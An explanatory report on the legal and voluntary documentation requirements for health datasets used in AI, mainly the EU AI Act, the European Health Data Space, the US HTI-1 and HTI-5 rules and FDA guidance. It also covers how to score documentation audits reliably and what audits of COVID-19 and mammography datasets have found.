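| EU AI Act, Article 10 and Annex IV | Companies that sell high-risk AI | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Regulators and the bodies that assess products |
| European Health Data Space | Organisations that hold health data | Binding for most data from March 2029 | Anyone, through a public catalogue |
| US certification rule HTI-1 | Makers of certified health-record software | In force, but ends within weeks | Users of the software |
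| FDA guidance on AI devices | Nobody, strictly speaking | Advice | FDA reviewers, with a public summary |
| NIH data-sharing policy | Grant applicants | Condition of funding | The funder |
| NeurIPS metadata rule | Authors who submit datasets | Condition of submission | Reviewers, then the public |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. They also include some systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, such as software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

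Article 10 covers the data that providers, the companies that put systems on the market, use to train, validate and test those systems. Providers must address eight matters, including the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, any gaps, and biases that could harm people's health or rights. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Accurately documenting bad data would not satisfy this requirement, because it applies to the data themselves.

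Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that a provider must write before selling a high-risk AI system. It uses the word "datasheets" for the description of the training data, but doesn't prescribe the questions in Gebru and colleagues' "Datasheets for Datasets". The description must cover the data's provenance, scope and main characteristics, and how the provider obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned them. Providers must also describe their validation and test data.

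None of these duties applies yet. They would have started on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them less than a week before, because technical standards were late and many national authorities were not ready. Providers of systems on the list of sensitive uses now have until 2 December 2027, and providers of AI in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. These products include medical devices, according to National Law Review. The amendments also simplify documentation for small and medium-sized companies and some slightly larger ones, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

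A company that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A scan-reading program that first goes on sale in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years without an Annex IV datasheet. But the 2024 Act set a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospital software.

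The European Commission may also reduce the duties for medical devices before they apply. By 2 August 2027 it has to specify which duties it will limit for products covered by other laws that give equivalent protection. Device law already requires manufacturers to manage risks, so the risk-management duties are obvious candidates for limits. Device law has no close equivalent of Article 10, so that article's rules on training data are more likely to remain.

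Annex IV documentation is not public, so an outside auditor may never see the datasheet of a product that doctors use every day. Providers keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years and show it to any body that assesses the product. Hospitals receive instructions for use, which must include information about the training and test data only "when appropriate".

The Act places these duties on the provider even if somebody else made the dataset. A company that trained a stroke model on the Kaggle table could not describe how the data were obtained, so it would probably need different data once the rules apply. That could give dataset creators a commercial reason to write datasheets, as electronics manufacturers have long had.

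Providers can already use one of the 2026 amendments, which concerns the demographic data that creators often lack. Under the new Article 4a, they may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough. They must record why they needed the sensitive data, must not pass them to anyone else, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Assessors who arrive after the deletion cannot repeat the analysis, so a provider should document its methods and results in full.

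### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU law that entered into force in March 2025, gives researchers and companies a common way to apply for health data, including for training AI. Unlike the AI Act, it requires data holders themselves, such as hospitals and disease registries, to document their data, though it exempts individual researchers and very small companies.

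Each holder must describe its datasets to a national health data access body, which publishes the descriptions in a machine-readable catalogue. A description covers the source, scope, main characteristics and nature of the data, and the conditions for access. The holder must check at least once a year that the description is still accurate.

Some datasets must also carry a data quality and utility label. The label is compulsory if public money supported the collection and processing of the data, and optional otherwise. It covers six areas:

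- documentation, including a data dictionary;
- technical quality, such as completeness and accuracy;
- the holder's procedures for managing quality and examining bias;
- the period and population covered;
- how long it takes to add new data and to supply data to approved users;
- changes such as merging the dataset with another.

The second area goes further than a datasheet because holders must assess their own data as well as describe them. They must also give the access body enough documentation to verify the label, and the body can revoke a label that turns out to be wrong.

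These duties will apply to most kinds of health data from March 2029 and to the rest, including genomic data, from March 2031. The Commission has until March 2027 to set the label's specifications and the minimum content of the descriptions.

### How the legal content compares with a datasheet

A hospital that has completed a datasheet will have much of what the two EU laws require, but the overlap is uneven.

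| Datasheet section | AI Act | European Health Data Space |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Original purpose of collection, for personal data | No counterpart |
| Composition | Scope, main characteristics, quantity, gaps, representativeness | Scope, nature, data dictionary, completeness, population coverage |
| Collection process | Origin of the data; how the provider obtained and selected them | Source and period |
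| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Merging, additions and links to other datasets |
| Uses | Suitability for one system's purpose; possible biases | Examination of bias, but no list of unsuitable uses |
| Distribution | No counterpart | Conditions and waiting time for access |
| Maintenance | Updating of the data | Yearly check of the description; quality management |

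Neither law requires the document to include the answers to several useful datasheet questions, such as who funded the dataset, exactly what wording patients were given, and what will happen to old versions. Data protection law governs notice and consent separately, but a company can comply with it without putting the wording in an Annex IV file.

Article 10 of the AI Act also requires providers to deal with their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, such as the care-management company's assumption that spending represents need. The datasheet has no question about these assumptions, and one is worth adding to any datasheet for health data, whether or not the Act applies.

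### The end of source attributes in the United States

American hospitals have had access to some of this information since January 2025, but the rule that gives them access is about to lapse. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to National Law Review.

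ONC's HTI-1 rule covers predictive tools in certified software, such as an alert for sepsis or a score for readmission risk. Developers must supply 31 "source attributes" for each tool (*Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, Nonalgorithmic blog, 2026). These include who built and funded the tool, its intended use, known risks and performance, and how the developer will maintain it. For the training data, developers must supply the criteria for including patients, how well the data represent demographic groups, and how relevant the data are to the setting where the tool will run.

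Users must be able to access this information in plain language within the software, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC's guidance *Decision support interventions* states that a vendor supplying a predictive tool as part of its certified product must provide the attributes even if another company developed the tool.

The format is shorter than a datasheet, but it includes both a tool's output and its intended use, so a hospital could notice a mismatch between them like the one in the care-management algorithm.

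ONC's HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, ends these requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it removes the source attributes for predictive tools and the duties to keep them up to date and manage the tools' risks. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three amendments, which take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*). The proposal had scheduled the change to decision-support tools for the main effective date (ONC, *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*). In early December the source attributes are therefore still compulsory, but only for a few more weeks.

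In proposing the change, ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason is a serious one, because designers of documentation tools have rarely shown that their tools work. But the requirement was less than a year old when ONC proposed to drop it, so there had been little time to show any benefit.

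ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, also argues that developers will have more time for healthcare providers' technological needs. The saving from this change is hard to judge because the headline figure of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. ONC had originally proposed to remove 34 criteria. It kept 20 of those but went ahead with the change to the source attributes.

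Hospitals can still ask for the same information when they buy software. Vendors have already written it for their existing tools, so supplying it should take little work. Hospitals can also make it a term of the contract, though this will be easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural clinic.

### What the FDA wants to know about data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI that counts as a medical device. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe how and where they collected their training and test data, which patients they included, and how well those patients represent the people the device is meant for in the United States. It also recommends that manufacturers explain how they kept the test data independent of the training data.

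The draft is particularly thorough about the reference standard, the answers the manufacturer treats as correct. It covers how the manufacturer established these answers, which clinicians took part, their qualifications and how they settled disagreements. A team that has answered the Healthsheet's questions on labels will already have most of this information.

FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach that satisfies the law, but they have good reason to follow it because reviewers can ask for missing information before they authorise a device. Manufacturers give the detailed answers to the FDA in confidence, and the public gets a summary.

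The FDA's review will not fully replace HTI-1. For example, US law excludes hospital administration software from the definition of a medical device, so a score that predicts missed appointments may be left with no federal documentation requirement. In the UK, the machine-learning principles that advise developers to keep training and test sets independent are also guidance.

### Funders, journals and catalogues

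Funders and publishers can require documentation as a condition of funding or publication. Since January 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required applicants whose research will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data, which becomes a condition of the grant. But researchers write the plan before collecting any data, so it cannot describe who dropped out or how the labels turned out, and NIH does not require a datasheet afterwards. Its Bridge2AI programme goes further by publishing curated datasheets for its centres, but it has only a few.

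The compulsory Croissant metadata at NeurIPS is one of the firmest rules, but it reaches only people who want to publish there.

Some journals publish dataset descriptions as standalone articles, which gives researchers academic credit for the work. *Scientific Data*, for example, calls these articles Data Descriptors. Authors have to deposit the data in a repository, explain their methods and include a technical validation section with evidence that the data are reliable. A datasheet does not require that evidence. A published article is fixed, however, so a hospital that keeps adding patients to its dataset still needs a document it can update.

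Repositories differ greatly in what they require. PhysioNet, which hosts MIMIC-III, has a standard structure for dataset descriptions, and its editors review each submission before release. The structure includes a conflict-of-interest statement, one of the elements missing from all five forms that Heinke and colleagues compared. Hugging Face lets people upload data without a dataset card. Because a repository controls release, a short compulsory form at that point would probably cover more datasets than any journal's policy.

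Catalogues collect documentation but may not hold the data. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) runs ATLAS, a catalogue of cards for radiology datasets and AI models. Having both in one place helps a hospital that is considering a model, because the model's own card may contain little information about the patients in its training data. No law requires a listing in ATLAS, and a listing does not show that a regulator has reviewed the product.

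## Turning a documentation checklist into an audit

An auditor needs to score every dataset in the same way, but a datasheet's open questions don't allow this as they stand. Researchers who use checklists to assess published studies have the same difficulty, and *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms* finds no consistency in how they score the items. The rule for scoring inapplicable items can by itself move a dataset's score from 45% to 65%.

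A sound audit has eight steps:

1. Define the question and choose the resources.
2. Fix which sources count.
3. Split compound questions into single items.
4. Write rules for present, partial, absent and not applicable.
5. Pilot the rules on a few resources.
6. Have two people rate every resource independently.
7. Resolve their differences.
8. Publish the result for every item.

### The question and the sample

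An audit needs a question narrow enough to determine which datasets to include, which documents to read and which checklist items to keep. For example, auditors could ask whether someone who downloads a popular chest x-ray dataset can find out who labelled it. How good the documentation of medical datasets is in general is too broad a question to score.

The way auditors choose datasets limits what they can conclude. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2023) examined the 25 most popular datasets on each of Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. Popular datasets influence the most research, but they also tend to be old, so the results may understate how well people document new data. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) audited 114 datasets that contain human voices. The auditors found 77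 through a search that required more than ten citations, then added datasets that were mentioned in related papers or that they knew were commonly used.

Neither sample is random, so neither can be used to estimate a percentage for datasets in general. Auditors should write down the selection rule and the search date before they score anything, so that others can tell if they later drop an inconvenient dataset.

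### Which sources count

Rondina and colleagues read only the web page from which people download the data. *The Venus score for the assessment of the quality and trustworthiness* also draws on the main scientific paper and its supplement. Hutiri and colleagues accepted papers, datasheets, blog posts and websites, provided that the dataset's creators or their organisation had written them. The resulting scores are not comparable, because a dataset with a bare web page and an excellent paper would do badly under the first rule and well under the other two. Both kinds of score are useful, since the first measures what a downloader sees and the others come closer to measuring everything the creators have published.

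An audit also needs a rule for when raters should follow links. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), an assessment of documents about AI models, had its raters follow a link only if the main document made clear what specific information was there. Under that rule, "See the paper for our consent procedure" earns credit if the paper describes the procedure, and raters don't have to search an entire reference list.

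Auditors also need to decide whether the data files count as a source. If a file has a column headed "ethnicity" that no document mentions, it is safest to mark the item absent and note the column, because the audit concerns what the creators have explained. The same rule works for restricted hospital data, which the auditor may be unable to open. Creators can edit or delete a web page, so the auditor should save a dated copy of everything the raters read.

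### Single items and firm rules

Many datasheet questions contain several questions. For example, the consent question covers both whether people consented and the exact wording they agreed to. An auditor should treat these as separate items, so that a page stating only "All participants gave consent" gets credit for the first but not the second.

Checklist items that combine two questions produce results that are hard to interpret. Rondina and colleagues designed short fields for yes-or-no answers, but one field covers both the people who processed and labelled the data and their pay. Hugging Face datasets scored 44% on this field and the other repositories scored zero. The difference came from tags on Hugging Face's dataset cards that partly indicate who did the work, so the 44% is not the share of datasets that report what workers earned.

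Splitting checklist questions into separate items makes the audit longer and can skew a simple total, because a topic with nine items counts nine times as much as a topic with one. Auditors should split a question only where a real document could answer one part and omit another.

Each item then needs written rules, preferably with examples. The table shows possible rules for the item "Who assigned the diagnostic labels?"

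| Judgement | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Gives the number of labellers and their qualifications, or names the program that made the labels | "Two consultant radiologists labelled every scan" |
| Partial | Gives some of this information | "Experts labelled the scans" |
| Absent | Gives none of it | "The dataset has labels for 14 diseases" |
| Not applicable | The documentation establishes that there are no labels | "We release the raw scans without labels" |
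| Stated as unknown | The creators say that they do not know | "We have no record of who assigned the labels" |

The last row needs a separate code so that admissions of ignorance do not get lost among the blanks.

Raters should use "not applicable" only when a documented fact justifies it. For example, if the records in the stroke table on Kaggle are synthetic, there were no patients to ask for consent and the consent item doesn't apply. But nobody has established where the records came from, so raters should mark the item "absent". If they could mark it "not applicable" without evidence, the table would get a higher score because its creator explained so little.

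Checklist items can also misclassify honest negative answers. Hutiri and colleagues phrase one indicator as "Does the document mention that data subjects provided consent?" and define "no" as an absence of information. A document stating that nobody consented would also get a "no", although it tells users what they need to know. It is better to ask neutrally, "Does the document state whether people consented?", and to record separately whether they did.

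### Pilot, rate, resolve

Rules that seem clear to their author often fail on real documents. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* describes a process in which six people first rated the same ten documents, and the team then investigated their disagreements and revised the rules. A second round with 15 new documents gave a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.59. The team clarified the questions that had caused trouble and tested those questions on 15 more documents, where their kappa rose to 0.73. One person then rated the full set alone, which saved labour but left no way to tell whether that person's judgement drifted over the following weeks.

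It is safer to have two people rate everything, ideally including one who did not write the rules. In a large audit, having raters overlap on only a subset is a reasonable compromise. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), five doctoral students evaluated 150 dataset cards, with 30 cards used to check their consistency. Their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical ratings, was 0.76.

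Auditors should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their scores. The two Venus raters' scores had a correlation of 0.66 before they worked through their disagreements and 0.96 afterward. Only the first figure indicates how closely a new pair of raters might agree. Correlation is also a weak measure of agreement, because if one rater always scored 0.2 points higher than the other, their scores would still correlate perfectly.

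The Venus team averaged the ratings that still differed. Averages make sense for fine-grained scores, but for a yes-or-no item they turn one "yes" and one "no" into a half, which looks like a "partial" that neither rater chose. It is better to have a third person read the disputed passage and decide, giving a reason. The original ratings should stay in the published file.

### Working out agreement

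Suppose two raters each make the same 100 yes-or-no judgements.

| | Second rater: yes | Second rater: no |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: yes | 60 | 10 |
| First rater: no | 10 | 20 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, so raw agreement is 80%. But each rater answered "yes" 70 times, and two people who answered at random at that rate would often agree by luck. Both would say "yes" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "no" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which makes 58% in all. Cohen's kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

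kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

The raters therefore achieved only about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For an item such as consent, that would be a good reason to rewrite the rule and repeat the rating.

Kappa can mislead as well. Suppose almost every dataset reports the item, and the raters both say "yes" 78 times, both say "no" twice, and disagree ten times in each direction. Raw agreement is still 80%, but chance agreement is now about 79%, so kappa falls to 0.05. An audit should therefore publish the four counts, raw agreement and kappa for each item, because a good overall kappa can hide one item on which the raters hardly agreed.

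### What to publish

*Assessing the AI Readiness of Construction Datasets* (2026) uses a record format that would also suit health data. The evaluator gives a short rationale and supporting evidence for each score, marks inapplicable attributes as "N/A", and flags cases where there is too little evidence for a final judgement. A health audit could also record the quoted passage, its location, and the date the rater read it. Dataset creators could then point to anything the raters had missed.

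Item-level results also help readers find mistakes in the audit itself. In the article by Rondina and colleagues, the text reports summary statistics as present for all the UC Irvine datasets, but the results table lists them as present for none. The overall figure of 50% shows that the table is right. A reader who had only a total for each repository could not have noticed the discrepancy. The raw results are harder to check because the article links to a temporary folder on a file-sharing site. They would be better stored in a repository under a permanent identifier.

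### Five working instruments

Rondina and colleagues call their instrument the Documentation Test Sheet, and Hutiri and colleagues call their indicators TEDI. The Venus score has ten questions for biomedical data. Two other instruments mostly examine the data files. *Datasheets for AI and medical datasets (DAIMS)* (Zargari Marandi, Frahm and Milojevic, 2025) combines an adapted datasheet with a checklist for medical tables. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) presents a standard for medical images with a program that tests whether a dataset follows it.

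| Instrument | What it covers | Items and possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation Test Sheet | Repository page | 39 fields: yes, no, not applicable | Average of the applicable fields |
| TEDI | Documents by the creators | 143 indicators: no, yes, yes with evidence, not applicable | Share of datasets that address each category |
| Venus score | Repository and main paper | 10 questions, each scored from 0 to 1 | Total out of 10 |
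| DAIMS checklist | Mostly the data table | 24 items: done, not done, unsure | Done ÷ (done + not done) |
| VIDS validator | Folders and files | 21 rules: pass, fail, warning, skipped | Compliant if no rule fails |

#### The Documentation Test Sheet

Very few of the 100 datasets in Rondina and colleagues' audit scored 50% or higher. The pages were most complete on how the datasets could be used and least complete on how the creators had collected and processed the data. Among the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information on consent. The table shows how much some results depended on the repository.

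| Information | All | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UC Irvine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and terms of use | 79% | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Missing values | 50% | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Recommended training and test sets | 31% | 92% | 8% | 12% | 12% |
| When the data were collected | 19% | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ethical review | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

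Rondina and colleagues found that information was common where a repository's form had a field for it and almost absent elsewhere, so such large gaps probably have little to do with how conscientious the dataset creators were. This is the audit's most useful finding, because a repository can add a field far more easily than it can persuade thousands of people to write more.

Every dataset failed the same six of the sheet's 39 fields, so these fields lower every score without separating good pages from bad ones. Three of the six, including plots of pairs of variables and a probabilistic model, match modules in the first Dataset Nutrition Label that its designers later dropped. Rondina and colleagues lacked the resources to test the sheet's consistency, so nobody knows how closely a second team's scores would match theirs.

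#### TEDI

TEDI's best feature is that it distinguishes "yes" from "yes with evidence". A document that only states that consent was voluntary gets a "yes". If it also reproduces the message participants received, it gets "yes with evidence", and readers can judge whether people were free to refuse.

Hutiri and colleagues published their results by category rather than by indicator, marking a category "yes" if a dataset met any one of its indicators. Consent has nine indicators, so a dataset that met one counted the same as one that met all nine. They describe this as the most optimistic view of the documentation, but the results were still poor. Of the ethical categories, only ownership and licensing was covered by more than half of the datasets, and naming a licence was enough to qualify. Consent and privacy were largely missing from datasets scraped from the internet or derived from other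 datasets.

#### The Venus score

The Venus team scored the documentation of 12 biomedical datasets, including medical records, gene measurements and heart recordings. Totals ranged from 2.7 to 8.1 out of 10, with an average of 5.86, and five datasets scored above 6. The items on measurement noise and possible inaccuracies had the lowest averages, at 0.16 and 0.18 out of 1. A set of heart recordings from 1989 had the second-highest total, so good documentation is possible without a modern form.

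Scores on a continuous scale leave a lot to judgement, even when the parts of each question are weighted. The last question is whether a dataset is available online without restrictions. A cancer drug dataset that requires registration got 0.75, but MIMIC-III, an intensive care dataset whose users must take a course and sign an agreement, got the full point. A simple rule, such as deducting 0.25 for any access condition, would have prevented this inconsistency.

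#### DAIMS

The DAIMS checklist is for teams preparing tabular data for machine learning. Software can check the first 15 items, such as whether each patient has a unique identifier and whether values fall within the ranges in the data dictionary, which defines every variable. People check the rest, including whether the entries follow international standards and whether anyone has corrected errors such as a body mass index of 2,000. The dictionary also has an unusual and useful column for each variable's typical measurement error, such as ±5 mmHg for systolic blood pressure.

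An outside auditor should be careful with the score because the formula counts only items marked "done" or "not done" and leaves out those marked "unsure". A team with 12 items done, six not done and six unsure would get 12/18, or 67%. If "unsure" counted as not done, it would get 12/24, or 50%. Under a literal reading of the formula, a team that leaves an item "unsure" scores higher than one that checks and finds it was not done.

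Some items also depend on taste or purpose. The checklist gives credit for grouping rare categories, which may help a model, but Alderman and colleagues warned that this can hide small ethnic groups under "other". The 24 items mostly concern the table, so a perfect score would provide no information about consent or recruitment. The accompanying datasheet covers those topics but is not scored.

#### The VIDS validator

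The VIDS program checks that certain folders and files exist, that the files are structured correctly, and that some fields are filled in. It gives the same result every time, so inter-rater agreement is not a concern. A lighter profile for early projects omits the rules on quality reports and on training and test sets. This profile has 15 rules by the article's count but 16 in the article's list.

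Muthu and Shalen tested the validator on a dataset they made from 100 patients' scans in LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans on which radiologists marked lung nodules. The dataset passed all 21 rules, although the radiologists are anonymous and listed only as a panel. The provenance rule requires only a name or identifier for the annotator and either a date or a tool. Muthu and Shalen graded agreement between the radiologists' outlines as "poor" for 27 of the 89 patients with usable annotations. They are open about this, and intend the standard to make such weaknesses visible without ruling them out.

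### What to do with inapplicable and partial items

Suppose a checklist has 20 items. A dataset's documentation reports nine of them and omits seven, and the other four do not apply. Auditors have used at least two of the three calculations below.

| Treatment of the four inapplicable items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as missing | 9/20 | 45% |
| Leave them out | 9/16 | 56% |
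| Count them as reported | 13/20 | 65% |

Leaving out items that don't apply is the fairest choice. The Documentation Test Sheet does this, and so does *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models*, a review of how well studies follow TRIPOD, the forerunner of TRIPOD+AI. Another TRIPOD audit, *Poor reporting of multivariable prediction model studies*, treats inapplicable parts of an item as reported, which is convenient when an item has several parts but gives credit for information that nobody supplied.

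The ranking of two datasets can depend on how an audit scores inapplicable items. Suppose one dataset reports 9 items on a 20-item checklist, and only 16 items apply to it. It scores 45% if the four inapplicable items count as missing, 56% if they are excluded, and 65% if they count as reported. A second dataset that reports 10 items, with all 20 applicable, scores 50% under every rule, so it ranks above the first dataset under the first rule and below it under the other two. An audit should therefore print the fraction beside the percentage, as in "9 of 16 (56%)".

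Partial answers have a similar effect. If one dataset has eight complete answers out of 16 and another has six complete and six partial, half credit puts the second ahead, at 56% to 50%. If only complete answers count, the second falls to 38%. *Reporting Quality of Studies Developing and Validating Melanoma Prediction Models* uses the stricter rule, giving an item a point only if the study addresses all of its parts. Strict scoring suits items whose parts are useless alone, such as a measurement and its unit. For most other items, publishing partial answers as a separate count is more informative.

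### Weights

A total score weights each topic by the number of questions about it, even if nobody chose those weights. Two of the ten Venus questions are about noise and inaccuracy, so these topics make up 20% of the score. But the Venus team estimates that they make up less than 2% of the datasheet's questions.

Kaggle's usability score, which the site displays for its datasets, shows how badly a checklist's weights can be chosen. Kaggle published the 11 fields but not their weights, so the Venus team worked them out from datasets that were missing only one field. A subtitle was worth about 1.17 points out of ten. Provenance was worth 0.59, the same as a cover image. A table of patient data from an unknown source could therefore have scored 9.4 if every other field was complete.

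Penalties for missing critical fields help only a little. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which concerns records of AI models' components, uses a scoring tool that deducts 10% if two or three critical fields are missing and 20% if four or more are. A 70-point record missing two critical fields drops to 63 points, but it still scores higher than a 60-point record missing none.

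*From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* (Anghel, Anghel and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for clinical researchers with ten domains, each scored zero, one or two. Anghel and colleagues weight the domains equally because they know of no evidence for different weights. A total of 17 or more places a dataset in the top band, ready for model development. A dataset that was complete in nine domains but had no defined outcome for a model to predict would still score 18, so certain faults block a dataset whatever its total. The bands are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against results.

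#### How a subset changes the VIDS ranking

Besides the 21 validator rules, Muthu and Shalen defined 22 dimensions and scored four well-known public datasets on them, giving half a point for partial answers. Nine of the dimensions cover provenance, quality documentation and readiness for machine learning, such as who made the annotations and how closely the annotators agreed, and the other 13 cover folders, image files and annotation files. The datasets include BraTS, which contains brain tumour scans; CheXpert, which contains chest x-rays with labels that a program extracted from written reports; and the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, which has ten tasks in outlining structures in scans.

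| Dataset | All 22 dimensions | The nine dimensions alone |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS | 8.5 (39%) | 2.5 (28%) |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | 6.5 (30%) | 1.0 (11%) |
| LIDC-IDRI | 6.0 (27%) | 2.0 (22%) |
| CheXpert | 4.5 (20%) | 1.0 (11%) |

The Decathlon scores slightly higher than LIDC-IDRI on the full list, but LIDC-IDRI has twice the Decathlon's score on the nine dimensions. The Decathlon earns most of its points for well-organised files, while LIDC-IDRI gets credit for information about its annotators and their agreement. That information would matter more to someone who doubts the labels, whereas an engineer who wants to load the data quickly would care more about the files.

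Small scoring decisions can affect how datasets compare. BraTS gets half a point for provenance, although the article's text says the dataset provides no provenance for individual annotations. Without that half point, BraTS would tie with LIDC-IDRI across the nine dimensions. The scoring also has no "not applicable" option, so CheXpert can lose a point for lacking outlines of diseased areas, even though its labels describe whole x-rays.

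Muthu and Shalen were also scoring other people's datasets against their own standard, VIDS, under which a dataset in their format scores 22 out of 22. One dimension is whether a dataset has a marker file identifying its format. Another is whether its images are in NIfTI, the format VIDS adopted, whereas LIDC-IDRI's scans are in DICOM, the usual format in hospitals. The gaps in provenance are real and important, but the totals are low partly because the datasets' creators were not following VIDS.

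### When to report a total

A total score is useful for comparing similar resources, or versions of the same resource, scored by the same rules. A repository that makes its licence field compulsory could compare average scores before and after the change to see whether people also filled in more of the other fields. Before publishing a ranking, the auditor should recalculate it with partial answers worth nothing and with each group of items left out in turn. If the order changes, the ranking depends on the auditor's choices and should be published only with that warning. The auditor should also list any missing essential item, such as the origin of the labels, beside the total so that a high score doesn't hide the gap.

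In most other cases, a profile showing the result for each item is better than a total. Two datasets in the Venus audit have almost identical totals, 5.72 for a set of gene measurements from children's tumours and 5.73 for the cancer drug data. On information about age, sex and ethnicity, the first scored 0.7 and the second 0.05. A researcher who needs to compare men with women could reject the second dataset from its profile, but the totals wouldn't help.

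A profile is also the only fair way to present different kinds of resources, such as a table of blood tests and an archive of scans, because different items apply to them. The profiles from an audit of ten datasets on 20 items contain 200 results, which fit on one page.

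## What audits of health datasets have found

Most published audits of health datasets check fewer items than TEDI or the Documentation Test Sheet and focus on who the patients are. In two early audits in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Khan and colleagues reviewed public datasets of eye images in 2021, and Wen and colleagues reviewed skin cancer images in 2022. The eye review found 94 open datasets with 507,724 images from 122,364 patients, according to *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty*. Most came from Asia, North America and Europe. Later audits have covered COVID-19, mammography, heart failure, recordings of body signals, and children.

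### COVID-19 datasets

Developers proposed many AI models for reading COVID-19 chest x-rays within months of the first cases. In *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021) searched for the data behind such models. They found 112 datasets through Google's Dataset Search and 64 through papers from January 2020 to March 2021, with some overlap. Of these more than one hundred datasets, only nine qualified for a detailed assessment of bias.

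The others may not all have lacked documentation, because the team also excluded datasets with no real COVID-19 cases, collections of separate case reports, and "remixes", which copy, modify or combine other datasets. Most of the 112 failed because they were remixes or had no information about the patients. Kaggle hosted the great majority of these.

The researchers then assessed the nine with adapted versions of CHARMS, a checklist for reviews of prediction models, and BIAS, a checklist for image analysis competitions. The table shows some of the results.

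| Information | Datasets that report it, out of nine |
|---|---|
| General description of the images | 9 |
| Main purpose | 8 |
| Patients' sex | 7 |
| Patients' age | 6 |
| How the team recruited patients | 6 |
| Machine that took the x-rays | 6 |
| Ethical approval | 5 |
| Dates of the study | 3 |
| Possible limitations | 3 |
| Treatment | 2 |
| Race | 1 |

Nine COVID-19 x-ray datasets had passed a test of their documentation, so they were presumably better than average. Three of them mentioned possible sources of error, but none measured those errors properly.

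Developers rarely used the nine datasets. Most of the 201 peer-reviewed papers the team found that referred to COVID-19 x-ray datasets relied on others. Only one of the nine, ACTUALMED, appeared in more than two papers, and it had the poorest documentation. Timing partly explains the low use, because no paper mentioned any of the nine before November 2020, and developers building models in spring 2020 could not have chosen them.

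*Revealing transparency gaps in publicly available COVID-19 datasets* (Alderman, Charalambides and colleagues, 2024) examined 192 datasets found through Google's Dataset Search and articles in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers. Only 48% documented the country people came from and 43% their age. Under 25% included sex, gender, race or ethnicity. Information on labelling, ethical review and consent was often missing.

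Many of the datasets reused older data without making the source traceable, and some included pre-pandemic chest x-rays of children without saying so. If such a dataset uses the children's x-rays as its examples of people without COVID-19, and its COVID-19 patients are adults, a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults. Developers could spot this problem from the patients' ages, but most of the datasets did not report them.

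The audit is good evidence about the data that AI developers could easily find during the pandemic. It is weaker evidence about how carefully hospitals document their data, because someone who downloads a hospital's well-documented x-rays and uploads them again without the description creates another poorly documented dataset.

### Mammography, heart failure and body signals

Laws, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets*, searched studies of AI development up to June 2024 for breast x-ray datasets. They found 254, of which 190 were private, 36 had barriers that prevented access, and 28 were accessible.

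*Corrigendum to “Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets”* (2025) fixes an error about one dataset, Mammogram Mastery. The correction raises the number of datasets that reported race or ethnicity from 32 to 33 (13%), and the number that reported how many people were female or male from 76 to 77 (30%). It also adds one dataset to the counts for consent and for data from screening programmes, but does not change the overall findings.

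The 30% for sex or gender is probably less alarming than it looks, because nearly all mammograms are of women and some dataset creators may have thought it unnecessary to state this. But men can also get breast cancer, and a developer would want to know whether the data include men. In the original count, only one dataset said whether "female" and "male" meant sex or gender.

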